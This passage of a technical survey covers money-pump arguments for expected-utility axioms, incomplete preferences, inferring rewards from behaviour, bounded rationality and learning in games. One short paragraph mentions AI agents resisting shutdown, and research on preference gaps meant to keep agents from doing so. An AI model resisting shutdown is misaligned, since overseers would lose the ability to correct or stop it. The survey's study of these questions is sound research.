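The trader can also exploit this agent with a different sequence of offers. The agent can buy an apple immediately for 5 cents. If it waits, it can have a free pear, and if it waits again, it can choose between a free quince and a free apple. The agent reasons backwards. At the last stage it would take the quince, so at the middle stage it would take the pear, which it prefers to the quince. At the start it therefore chooses between an apple for 5 cents and a free pear, and it pays for the apple. It could have had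 the apple free by waiting twice, but only if it could have committed to taking the apple at the end.

Preferences without cycles can also lead to a sure loss if they violate independence. The agent that values a gamble at its mean minus its variance is again an example. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It will pay 0.1 to exchange this for a ticket that pays 9 on heads, because the smaller prize has less variance. If the coin lands heads, it will then pay 0.5 to turn the certain 9 back into 10. It ends with 9.4 after heads and −0.1 after tails, whereas the original ticket would have given it 10 or 0. The agent would make these trades even if it foresaw them both. The 0.5 fee is paid only after heads, which brings the two results closer together, so the agent values the whole package at −17.9 and the original ticket at −20.

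Bales finds no money pump for continuity in the literature. The closest case is an agent that regards some outcome as so bad that it will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent, a 1 per cent or even a 0.01 per cent chance of it. This may be strange, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so the loss is not guaranteed. It is also not obvious that a swindler could profit. If a stranger promises an infinite benefit in return for £100, the agent has to ask whether some other use of the £100 is more likely to produce one. The premise about exploitation therefore fails for continuity. Bales suggests dropping the axiom or keeping it as a simplifying assumption.

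### Incomplete preferences

Completeness is more contentious. Elliott Thornley's 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems usually cited for the first premise proves it. ("Coherence" in this debate means satisfying the axioms.) The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. Roughly, if no other policy does better than the agent's in some circumstances and worse in none, then the agent's policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent must have them.

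An agent with incomplete preferences has a gap between some options, meaning that it prefers neither and may still prefer neither after one is slightly improved. If it were indifferent, the improvement would make it prefer the improved option. In Thornley's example, an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg.

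Let A be the egg with $100, A⁻ the egg with $99, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ and has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap A for B and then B for A⁻. The agent has no objection to either swap, but if it makes both, it loses a dollar and gains nothing.

Unlike the fruit trader, this agent can refuse A⁻ without going against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A⁻ to B. Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. Under this rule, an agent that has given up A for B declines A⁻ and keeps the album.

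Thornley also shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent passed up X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y. This would conflict with its preferences only if it also preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, it would then prefer X to both Y and Z, and an agent that foresaw this would not have passed up X.

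In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends completeness with the same sequence of offers, which Ruth Chang had suggested in 1997. He assumes that what an agent may rationally choose at any point depends only on the options still open to it, so having once held A is irrelevant when it chooses between B and A⁻. Taking A⁻ is therefore permissible, and a series of permissible choices has produced a sure loss. Thornley's rule violates this assumption because it depends on an option that is no longer available. Even if the assumption is a sound principle of rationality, it is a poor basis for predicting what capable programs will do, since an engineer can easily give a program a record of what it has turned down. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply directly to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

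Bales suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is to model behaviour, although he leaves the issue open. His view has some support, because an agent that swaps A for B and then refuses A⁻ acts just like one that ranks B first, A second and A⁻ third, while an agent that keeps A acts like one that ranks A first. A utility function can therefore describe the choices in any single run afterwards, but it cannot predict them, because no single function fits every run. For example, a function that made A and B equal would imply that an agent holding A⁻ always accepts B in exchange, whereas an agent with a gap in its preferences may keep A⁻.

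Thornley's practical reason for defending such agents is that an agent with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown might not resist being switched off. Researchers have since trained small agents to have such gaps in their preferences.

### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* models an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee of subagents, each with an ordinary utility function and a veto. In his example, an agent won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom one for a pepperoni one. One subagent cares about pepperoni and the other about mushrooms, so each vetoes the trade that would make it worse off. The same model fits the egg and the album if one subagent cares about the egg and the money and the other about the album. The committee prefers A to A⁻ because one subagent gains and the other is indifferent, but it never swaps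 A for B, so the pump cannot start.

Such an agent still has what Wentworth calls a weak utility function. As long as its preferences contain no cycles, we can list the outcomes so that each one comes after every outcome the agent likes less, and use its position in the list as its utility. Preferred outcomes then get higher numbers, but a higher number does not always indicate a preference. If the agent has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, pepperoni could get 1 and mushroom 2, or the other way round.

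The idea came from financial markets. *Why Not Subagents?* recounts that Wentworth had wondered what utility function the world's markets maximise, given how hard they are to exploit. He concluded that a market of utility-maximising traders can be impossible to exploit even if the market itself has no utility function. Each trader can refuse a deal that makes him worse off, and which deals the traders refuse depends on how earlier trades have distributed their wealth.

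However, vetoes can prevent trades that would benefit every member on average. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offers the pizza committee receives. On heads it can give up one slice of pepperoni for three of mushroom, and on tails one slice of mushroom for three of pepperoni. With vetoes, it refuses both. If the members agree before the toss to accept either offer, each loses one slice half the time and gains three the other half, for an average gain of one. A committee that made all such agreements would trade the two toppings at a consistent rate, as a single expected utility maximiser would. Considerations like this led Wentworth to revise his view, and a commenter on Thornley's post likewise argued that adding trade over time to the committee model brings back something closer to expected utility.

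The example is a stronger objection to vetoes than to incomplete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences is free to accept or refuse each swap, so it can decide in advance to accept both and keep to that plan without ranking the toppings in general. And a committee that refuses both offers misses a gain but does not suffer a sure loss.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

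One could defend even the fruit trader by supposing that it values a quince at noon more than an apple at noon, a pear at one o'clock more than a quince at one o'clock, and an apple at two o'clock more than a pear at two o'clock. Those preferences contain no cycle, and paying for the three swaps satisfies them.

Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that every policy maximises the utility function over complete histories that gives 1 for doing what the policy already does. This is true of a robot that only twitches and of an agent with incomplete preferences, since the function only has to fit the agent's actions. Shah concluded that calling a system an expected utility maximiser does not imply that it pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

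If outcomes are complete histories, every agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility, so the conclusion of the argument from exploitation is true but rules nothing out. The conclusion does rule out some behaviour if outcomes are just fruit and money, but someone must first show that the agent cares about nothing else. Bales therefore holds that the model is useful only with independent evidence about which utility functions and beliefs AI systems are likely to have. That evidence might come from studying current training methods, or from an argument that capable agents tend to have simple goals.

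Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), considers assigning utility to momentary states of the world instead. An agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only states matter, it has wasted $150 getting back to where it started, but if whole histories matter, it may have wanted the trip. Ngo knows of no theorem that favours states, and he points out that some reasonable goals cannot be defined over them. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world in any one year may contain no record of whether anybody read it in the others.

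The traveller also does not return to exactly the same state, since it is older and has new memories. Strictly speaking, the round trip therefore does not prove that its preferences over states are inconsistent. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by his general argument. The difficulty does not depend much on how the terms are defined, because anyone who calls the round trip a mistake has already decided which differences matter between the traveller's first and last states in San Francisco.

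### How strong the pressure is

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but replies that the question is what behaviour is likely. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also grants that Shah's argument is technically sound, but argues that it misses a connection between the axioms and the pursuit of goals. Grace locates the connection inside the agent. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second is likely to drive off, once the couple agrees where to go.

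Her more realistic case is an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership to add morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes. An outsider can invent a utility function that this sequence maximises. But if the program has internal preferences for saving money and for better memberships, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. The program may correct itself, its designers may correct it, or a less wasteful competitor may replace it.

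Grace thinks that such corrections usually leave an agent close to where it began. If an agent has no settled view on whether to buy a red ball when the price is between ten and fifteen blue ones, she expects it to settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to develop a desire for one exact sequence of trades, as the defence of the twitching robot would require. Since an agent that stops working against itself gets more done, she infers that more coherent agents will also tend to look more goal-directed. This is a plausible guess, and Grace presents it as one. She adds that the strength of the pressure towards coherence is unknown, and that it has not made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

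Grace also wrote a page for AI Impacts that lists the conditions necessary for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make the problem a priority, take the loss as a reason to become consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. She concludes that the pressure to reform may often be too weak to matter.

Bales observes that competition has not eliminated exploitable institutions. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences even when no member's own preferences are cyclic. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

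An agent vulnerable to a money pump is harmed only if somebody knows about the vulnerability, wants to exploit it and has the goods to trade. An agent that satisfies the axioms can still lose to fraud, threats or a better-informed investor, so a determined opponent can use another method. The effort needed to make a system's preferences consistent could instead be spent improving its knowledge of financial markets. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable once the description of the world is sufficiently detailed, so any real system can only approximate it.

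An agent may have reasons of its own not to remove a cycle in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it is designing a successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to reverse one of the three, say by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then spend resources to replace C with A, which the designer considers worse.

Bales judges that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the advantages. This leaves the weaker claim that development pushes capable systems towards expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. That claim seems about right, and it is compatible with the inconsistent choices experimenters have measured in language models. How strong the push is has to be settled case by case.

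### What reinforcement learning penalises

Reinforcement learning can provide such pressure. Suppose a Q-learning program trades fruit, pays 5 cents for each swap and receives no other reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, going round the cycle for ever has a return of −5/(1 − 0.9) = −50 cents, while keeping the apple has a return of 0. If the program stores its estimates in a table and they have converged, it will never choose the cycle. The table also rules out gaps in its preferences, because the program can always compare two numbers.

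What the program learns depends on the reward. If the engineer adds a commission of 8 cents for each swap, one trip round the cycle earns 24 cents and costs 15, so training strengthens the habit. A money pump makes an agent lose something it values, but training responds only to losses that lower the reward. These losses coincide only to the extent that the agent has come to value what the reward measures.

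*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assumes in its proof that every reward before the final state is zero. Under that assumption, an agent that pays to go around a cycle and ends up with the same fruit and less money has wasted the money, provided that money has value at the end. If the earlier rewards can be anything, some choice of them will justify the cycle, so consistency alone does not rule it out. The proof also requires the agent to know what state it is in. An uncertain agent may have good reason to pay to go somewhere and come back, because it can learn something on the way.

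The loss also has to occur during training. If swaps are free in the training environment, trading in a cycle costs nothing and the program may learn to do it. A trader who later charges a fee can exploit the program, and if the engineers have frozen its parameters, its losses will not change its behaviour. Rare losses also have little effect on training. A cycle that costs 15 cents in one episode out of a thousand lowers the average return by 0.015 cents, which is easily obscured by the noise in policy-gradient training.

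Some researchers expect training to routinely leave inconsistencies of this kind. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* draws on shard theory, a hypothesis that reinforcement strengthens separate values, each tied to the contexts in which it was rewarded. If trained agents form values this way, they are unlikely to have one utility function for all contexts. For example, a program might be trained to buy red balls in some episodes and sell them in others, with a reward for each completed deal. It might learn to pay fifteen blue balls for a red one when buying, but accept ten when selling. A customer could then gain five blue balls each time they sold the program a red ball and bought it back. If no training episode combined the two roles, the program never received a lower reward for that loss.

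## Inferring utilities from what a learner does

A program can end up valuing something other than its reward, so an engineer who knows the reward may still not know which utility function, if any, describes the trained program. The engineer has to infer this from what the program does. Economists have done the same with consumers since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed deriving preferences from purchases. AI researchers later developed a similar method for agents that act over time. Both methods face what economists call the identification problem, which Rawat describes as the question of whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations.

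### Purchases and the consistency test

Suppose an agent buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another. If it maximises utility, it likes the first bundle at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, it likes the first more, because it could have bought the second and spent the change on something extra. This step assumes that more of any good is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function fits any purchases, so some such assumption is necessary.

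The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles in these comparisons. No chain of them may lead from a bundle back to itself if at least one comparison in the chain is strict. Two purchases are enough to violate it. A program with a budget of 10 buys fruit on two days:

| Prices | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | What the program buys |
|---|---|---|---|
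| Apple 2, pear 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 apples and 2 pears |
| Apple 1, pear 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 apples and 4 pears |

On each day the program rejects a cheaper bundle that it buys on the other day. The first purchase implies that the bundle with more apples has higher utility, and the second implies the opposite. In 1973 the economist Sydney Afriat proposed measuring how serious such a contradiction is by how much of the budget one has to disregard to remove it. Here the contradiction disappears if a rejected bundle counts as worse only when it cost less than 80 per cent of what the program spent, so the program's efficiency is 0.8.

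Every maximiser of an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, establishes the converse: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. Write $p^t$ for the prices and $x^t$ for the bundle in observation t. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

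$$u^s\le u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)$$

The number $u^t$ is the utility of the bundle bought, and $\lambda^t$ is the value of an extra unit of money at the time. A computer can find such numbers by linear programming, and they give a utility function directly:

$$U(x)=\min_t\left[u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\right]$$

Suppose the program had instead bought 2 apples and 6 pears on the first day, and 6 apples and 2 pears on the second. Each bundle would have cost 14 on the other day, so the program could not have afforded it and GARP holds. Setting both $u$'s to 0 and both $\lambda$'s to 1 satisfies the inequalities. The utility of a apples and b pears is then 10 less than the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b. Raising the first $u$ to 3 also satisfies the inequalities, but the resulting function ranks the first bundle above the second. Raising the second $u$ to 3 instead reverses the ranking.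 The purchases are consistent with utility maximisation but do not determine which bundle the program prefers.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) recommends estimating a set of utility functions and basing predictions on the whole set. Its main application is a radar that adapts its settings to what it tracks. A drone's manoeuvres serve as prices and the radar's responses as purchases, so the drone's operator can test whether the radar is optimising anything. Experimenters have given language models similar budget problems.

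Passing the test can mean little, because no two purchases can form a cycle if one day's budget allows everything the other's does and more. Failing it is also ambiguous if the program is still learning. GARP assumes that a single utility function governs every purchase, but the program's estimates may have changed between the two days while its reward stayed the same.

### Recovering a reward from a policy

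Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem for agents that act over time its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's policy and looks for a reward function that makes the policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities under action a, and $P_\pi$ the table under the observed policy π. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

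$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0$$

The expression $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The inequality therefore requires that no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. If R is zero everywhere, both sides are zero, so all actions are equally good and the condition holds for any policy.

Less trivial rewards can also lead to the same policy. In the engine problem, the manager earns 1 in each period with a fresh engine, and an enthusiast earns 1 for replacing a worn engine and nothing otherwise. Both do best to replace the engine at high mileage. They would choose differently if offered an engine that never wears out. The manager would value it at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, against 5.34 for an ordinary fresh engine. The enthusiast would value it at nothing and an ordinary fresh engine at about 3.1, because the ordinary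 one will eventually need replacing.

To choose among the rewards that could explain a policy, Ng and Russell selected the one under which the policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but the margin is no evidence that this reward is the true one. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) instead collect more data by observing the agent in several environments. They prove that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a small number of environments to identify the reward as fully as possible.

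Some ambiguity remains after any number of environments, but most of it is harmless. Rescaling the rewards changes only their units, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't affect the agent's choices, since in this setting it acts forever and collects the constant whatever it does. A reward of zero everywhere can't be ruled out either, because an indifferent agent might happen to behave like one with a goal. Engineers are well placed to use this method because they can run copies of a trained program in as many altered environments as they like, which economists can rarely do with households.

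An agent that acts partly at random reveals more, because the probabilities show how close the options are in value. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents with a softmax policy. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. In the engine example, there are four unknown rewards and only two independent probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can assign any value to each state and still find a reward that produces the policy. The choices reveal the total value of each action but not how much of it comes immediately and how much later. Observing a second agent with the same reward and a different discount factor can separate the two. If the environment meets a technical condition,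 the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

### Separating the reward from the planning

These methods assume that the agent plans perfectly, or errs only in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. Even an observer who knows the complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations that have never arisen, still has to divide it into a reward function and a planner.

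Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is suitable. For the policy of replacing the engine at high mileage, at least four quite different agents are possible:

- The manager has the original rewards and plans well.
- The agent has a reward of zero everywhere, and its planner outputs this policy whatever the reward.
- The agent gets 1 for each action that follows the policy and 0 for any other, and its planner takes the highest immediate reward.
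- The agent has the original rewards with every sign reversed, and its planner finds the worst possible policy for them.

Observing behavior in more environments does not resolve this, because the observer already knows the policy for every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve it either, although a manager who plans well seems a simpler explanation than one who is perfectly wrong about everything. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the reward and the planner. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The second and third agents come close to this minimum, because each can be described by adding a few lines of code to the policy. The program for the fourth is only two minus signs longer than the program for the first.

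Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any description of a human that people would accept is more complex than the policy alone. It has to include how strong each bias is, for instance how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. This claim is a conjecture with informal support, and measured simplicity always depends somewhat on the programming language. The result about reversed signs assumes much less, only that a minus sign adds little complexity in the chosen language. It is also more damaging, because a machine designed to help someone would pursue what that person wanted to avoid if it got the sign wrong.

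Their poker example shows how two opposite goals can lead to the same choice. Alice has a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably does not have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has them.

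Only an additional assumption can settle such a case. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a mistake. Amin and Singh's method works under the assumption that the agent plans perfectly. Cao and colleagues assume softmax choice with a known amount of randomness. Some researchers specify a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate its strength together with the preferences. Researchers can also observe the agent on tasks where its reward is known, learn how it plans, and assume that it plans the same way elsewhere.

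If we could read Alice's reasoning, we would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. We can read a computer program's code, but we still have to work out what its internal quantities represent, which is a large part of the difficulty with neural networks.

### When learning looks like a taste

A learning rule can make an agent appear to have a preference that its reward does not contain. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky option that gives 0 or 1.2 with equal probability. The reward includes no penalty for risk, and the risky option has the higher average, 0.6. The agent always takes the option with the higher estimated reward. After each try of the risky option, it moves its estimate for that option halfway towards the reward it received. This is the Q-learning update with a step size of 0.5 and no later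 states.

Suppose the estimate for the risky option starts at 0.6, its true average. If the first try pays nothing, the estimate falls to 0.3 and the program switches to the safe option. It never switches back, because it revises the estimate only when it tries the risky option. If the first try pays 1.2 and the second pays nothing, the estimate rises to 0.9, then falls to 0.45, and the program again switches for good. A longer run of wins only delays the switch. The estimate always stays below 1.2, so two losses in a row bring it below 0.3, and two losses in a row will eventually occur. On average the program tries the risky option fewer than three times, and there is a less than 3 per cent chance that it still chooses that option after ten tries.

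An observer who arrives later sees a program that always prefers a certain 0.5 to a gamble worth 0.6. An economist would describe this with a concave utility function. Under the square root, for example, the safe option has a utility of 0.71 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.55. The choices are consistent and would pass a test like GARP. But the description fails if the second option starts to pay a certain 0.6. A risk-averse agent that knew of the change would switch, whereas the program would stay with 0.5 because it still relies on its old estimate of the second option. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a concave reward with good planning and a linear reward with hasty learning have produced the same policy.

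Random exploration weakens the effect but does not remove it. Suppose the program picks an option at random in a tenth of the rounds, so that it tries the option it ranks lower in one round out of twenty. In the long run it still ranks the risky option lower about 93 per cent of the time. A low estimate lasts twenty rounds on average before the program tries the option again and can correct it, while the program revises a high estimate in nearly every round. A smaller step size helps more. With a step size of 0.01, the estimate is typically off by only about 0.04, and an ordinary streak of losses no longer pushes it below 0.5.

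Jerker Denrell and James March described this bias in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. They showed that learners who repeat what has gone well come to avoid risky and unfamiliar options, including some that are better than average. In 2002 Yael Niv and co-authors found a similar pattern in simulated bumblebees. They used artificial evolution to find good learning rules for collecting nectar, and the resulting bees avoided flowers with variable rewards even though they had no curved utility function. Even bees that had evolved in an environment without risk were risk-averse.

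### Noisy choice and costly choice

We can also describe an agent that fails to choose the best option as boundedly rational, meaning that it has ordinary preferences but limited means of acting on them. Economists and computer scientists have derived the softmax rule from this idea in two ways.

The first is random utility. Each time the agent chooses, the model adds an independent random amount to the utility of each option, and the agent takes the option with the highest total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with scale τ, the probability of choosing a over b is

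$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))/\tau}}$$

This is the softmax rule for two options. Observed choices can contradict it. Under the rule, the logarithm of the odds of choosing a over b equals the utility difference divided by τ, so the log odds around any cycle of options must sum to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, where the first wins two-thirds of its comparisons with the second, as does the second with the third and the third with the first. The odds are two to one each time, so the log odds sum to 3 log 2, and no utility function fits.

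Three people who are each consistent can produce these figures. If their rankings of the answers form the same cycle as those of the company board with three plans, each answer beats the next by two votes to one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a single reward to pooled judgements like these, so the reward it infers may not represent any person's utility or the group's. Dong and colleagues prove that describing the answers in more detail can make this worse. A finer description captures more of what people care about, but it also exposes disagreements, and therefore more cycles, that a cruder one hides by treating some different answers as identical. In their experiments on synthetic data and three sets of real preferences, the error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

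The second derivation treats precise choice as costly. The agent starts with default probabilities q(a) for its actions and pays for moving away from them. It chooses new probabilities p(a) to maximise

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)-\lambda\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The second sum measures, in units of information, how far the new probabilities are from the defaults, and λ is the utility subtracted per unit. The solution makes p(a) proportional to $q(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$, which is softmax when the defaults are equal. For example, if two options have utilities of 1 and 0, with equal defaults and λ = 1, always taking the better option yields 1 minus a penalty of 0.69, or 0.31. Tossing a coin yields 0.5 with no penalty. The softmax rule takes the better option 73 per cent of the time and yields 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62.

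In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) interpret 1/λ as the agent's degree of rationality and connect it to a search procedure. The agent draws candidates at random from its defaults, accepts each with a probability that rises with its utility, and stops at the first one it accepts. In a simulation with a million options, the number of candidates inspected grew roughly in proportion to 1/λ, while each increase brought a smaller gain in utility. Adding options does not lengthen the search if the mix of good and bad ones stays the same.

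With equal defaults, both derivations give the same probabilities, so observing choices under fixed conditions cannot distinguish them. Giving the agent more time to decide might, because extra time should make its choices more precise if it is short of time to search, but should make no difference if its tastes really fluctuate. Neither model fits the hot stove learner, whose errors nearly all go in one direction. An observer who assumed softmax choice and a linear reward would conclude that the risky option has an average reward below 0.5.

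The information cost has the same form as the penalty that many training procedures impose on language models for drifting from the original model. If training reached its optimum, the finished model would choose answers as a boundedly rational agent does, and the original model would supply the defaults. The analyst needs to know the defaults in advance, because any behaviour can be explained afterwards by setting the defaults equal to the observed policy and the utility to zero.

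## What learning converges to in games and against predictors

So far the learner's environment has not reacted to what it learns. An engine wears out at the same rate whatever is in the maintenance program's table. But a program that sets prices or bids in auctions may face other programs that are also learning, and as each one learns, it changes the problem for the rest. Economists usually predict the outcome with a Nash equilibrium, and often defend this by saying that the players will eventually reach one. Whether learning programs do so depends on the game and on how they learn.

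### Other learners as part of the environment

In the stag hunt, two agents each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, they earn 4 each. An agent that hunts stag alone earns 0, and an agent that hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

Suppose the second agent is a program that no longer learns and hunts stag in 90 per cent of rounds. The first agent then averages 3.6 from stag and 3 from hare, so Q-learning will settle on stag, just as it would if the payoffs came from a slot machine. Garrido-Merchán proves more generally that if every other agent's policy is fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is a best response to the others. If the others have a finite memory, the state must include what they remember.

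If the second agent also learns, it explores both actions evenly early in training, so hunting stag earns the first agent only 2 on average and the first agent learns to prefer hare. If the second agent later hunts stag more than three-quarters of the time, stag becomes the better choice, but the first agent's estimate for stag still reflects its partner's earlier behavior. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. More data does not remove it, because the correct value changes while the agent is estimating it. Many deep learning systems also train repeatedly on stored experience from games against policies the other agents no longer use. The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes fixed rewards and transition probabilities, so it does not apply here.

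Garrido-Merchán sorts the supposed correspondences between games and decision processes into three grades:

- An identity holds when both fields have named the same mathematical object. A multi-stage game with one player is a Markov decision process.
- An exact reduction holds when a theorem turns one problem into another and preserves its values and solutions. Warehouse robots that share a reward and take orders from a central scheduler can be treated as one agent that chooses a combined action for all of them.
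- An analogy holds when two problems look alike but the solutions carry over only under an extra assumption. The claim that an independent learner faces a Markov decision process belongs here, since it requires the other agents to stand still.

A correspondence can fall to a lower grade when circumstances change. If the warehouse robots lose contact with the scheduler and two plans are equally good, one robot may follow the first plan while another follows the second. The combined problem still has the same best value, but the robots may not achieve it.

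### Matching pennies and replicator dynamics

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the agents take turns to adjust, each playing the best response to the other's last move. From heads-heads, the second switches to tails, the first switches to tails, the second returns to heads, and the first follows, which brings them back to heads-heads. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each side with probability one half, which a program that always takes its highest-valued action cannot do.

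In fictitious play, each agent bases its response on the opponent's whole record. In Garrido-Merchán's simulation, both agents kept switching between heads and tails in ever longer runs, yet after 20,000 rounds each had played heads 50.25 per cent of the time. These averages approach the equilibrium, as they do in every two-player zero-sum game under this rule. But each agent's current policy does not approach it, and an opponent who knew that policy could win every round.

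Learners that adjust their probabilities gradually can also cycle. In 1997 Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin analysed a very simple form of reinforcement, in which the agent stores only a probability for each action. When an action earns a payoff u between 0 and 1, its probability moves a fraction αu of the way towards 1, and the others shrink in proportion. Suppose two actions have equal probabilities, pay 0.8 and 0.4, and α is 0.1. Playing the first raises its probability by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. Playing the second lowers the first's probability by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02. Each happens half the time, so the first action gains 0.01 on average. In general, the expected change in the probability of action a is

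$$\alpha\,\pi(a)\,[u(a)-\bar u]$$

where ū is the agent's average payoff. Without the α, this is the replicator equation, which biologists use for populations in which types that do better than average become more common. Börgers and Sarin proved that as α approaches zero, the learning process follows the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. The theorem does not cover the very long run, in which chance events can accumulate.

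For matching pennies, let x and y be the two agents' probabilities of heads. After rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, the equation becomes

$$\dot x=x(1-x)(2y-1),\qquad \dot y=y(1-y)(1-2x)$$

and the product x(1−x)y(1−y) never changes. It is 0.0625 at the equilibrium. If the agents start at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, it is 0.04, so they circle the equilibrium for ever without getting closer. Their average payoff over a full circuit is the equilibrium payoff, and a chart of average reward shows a flat line. In single-agent training a flat line usually means that learning has finished. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer has to measure exploitability, which is how much a best response could win against the current policy.

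With steps of finite size, the agents drift away from the equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán gives a simplified example in which one agent picks a number x, the other picks y, and they receive xy and −xy. If both follow their gradients from the point (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium at zero grows from 1.41 to 3.83 in 200 steps. A smaller step only slows the drift. If each agent instead calculates its gradient at the point they would both reach after a trial step, the distance falls from 1.41 to 0.52 in 200 steps.

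Softmax exploration can also stop the cycling. A form of Q-learning that updates all its action values at once follows the replicator equation with an extra term, which pulls the action probabilities towards equality. In matching pennies, this makes the cycling probabilities spiral in to the centre, where each agent plays both actions equally often. In general, the resting points of this process are quantal response equilibria, in which each agent responds by softmax to the softmax choices of the others. These equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the temperature falls, but can differ from Nash equilibria at any fixed temperature.

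### What no-regret learning guarantees

Some learning rules come with a guarantee that holds in every game, though it is a weaker one than reaching a Nash equilibrium. An agent's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, assuming the others had played as they did:

$$\text{Regret}_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u(a,b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\right]$$

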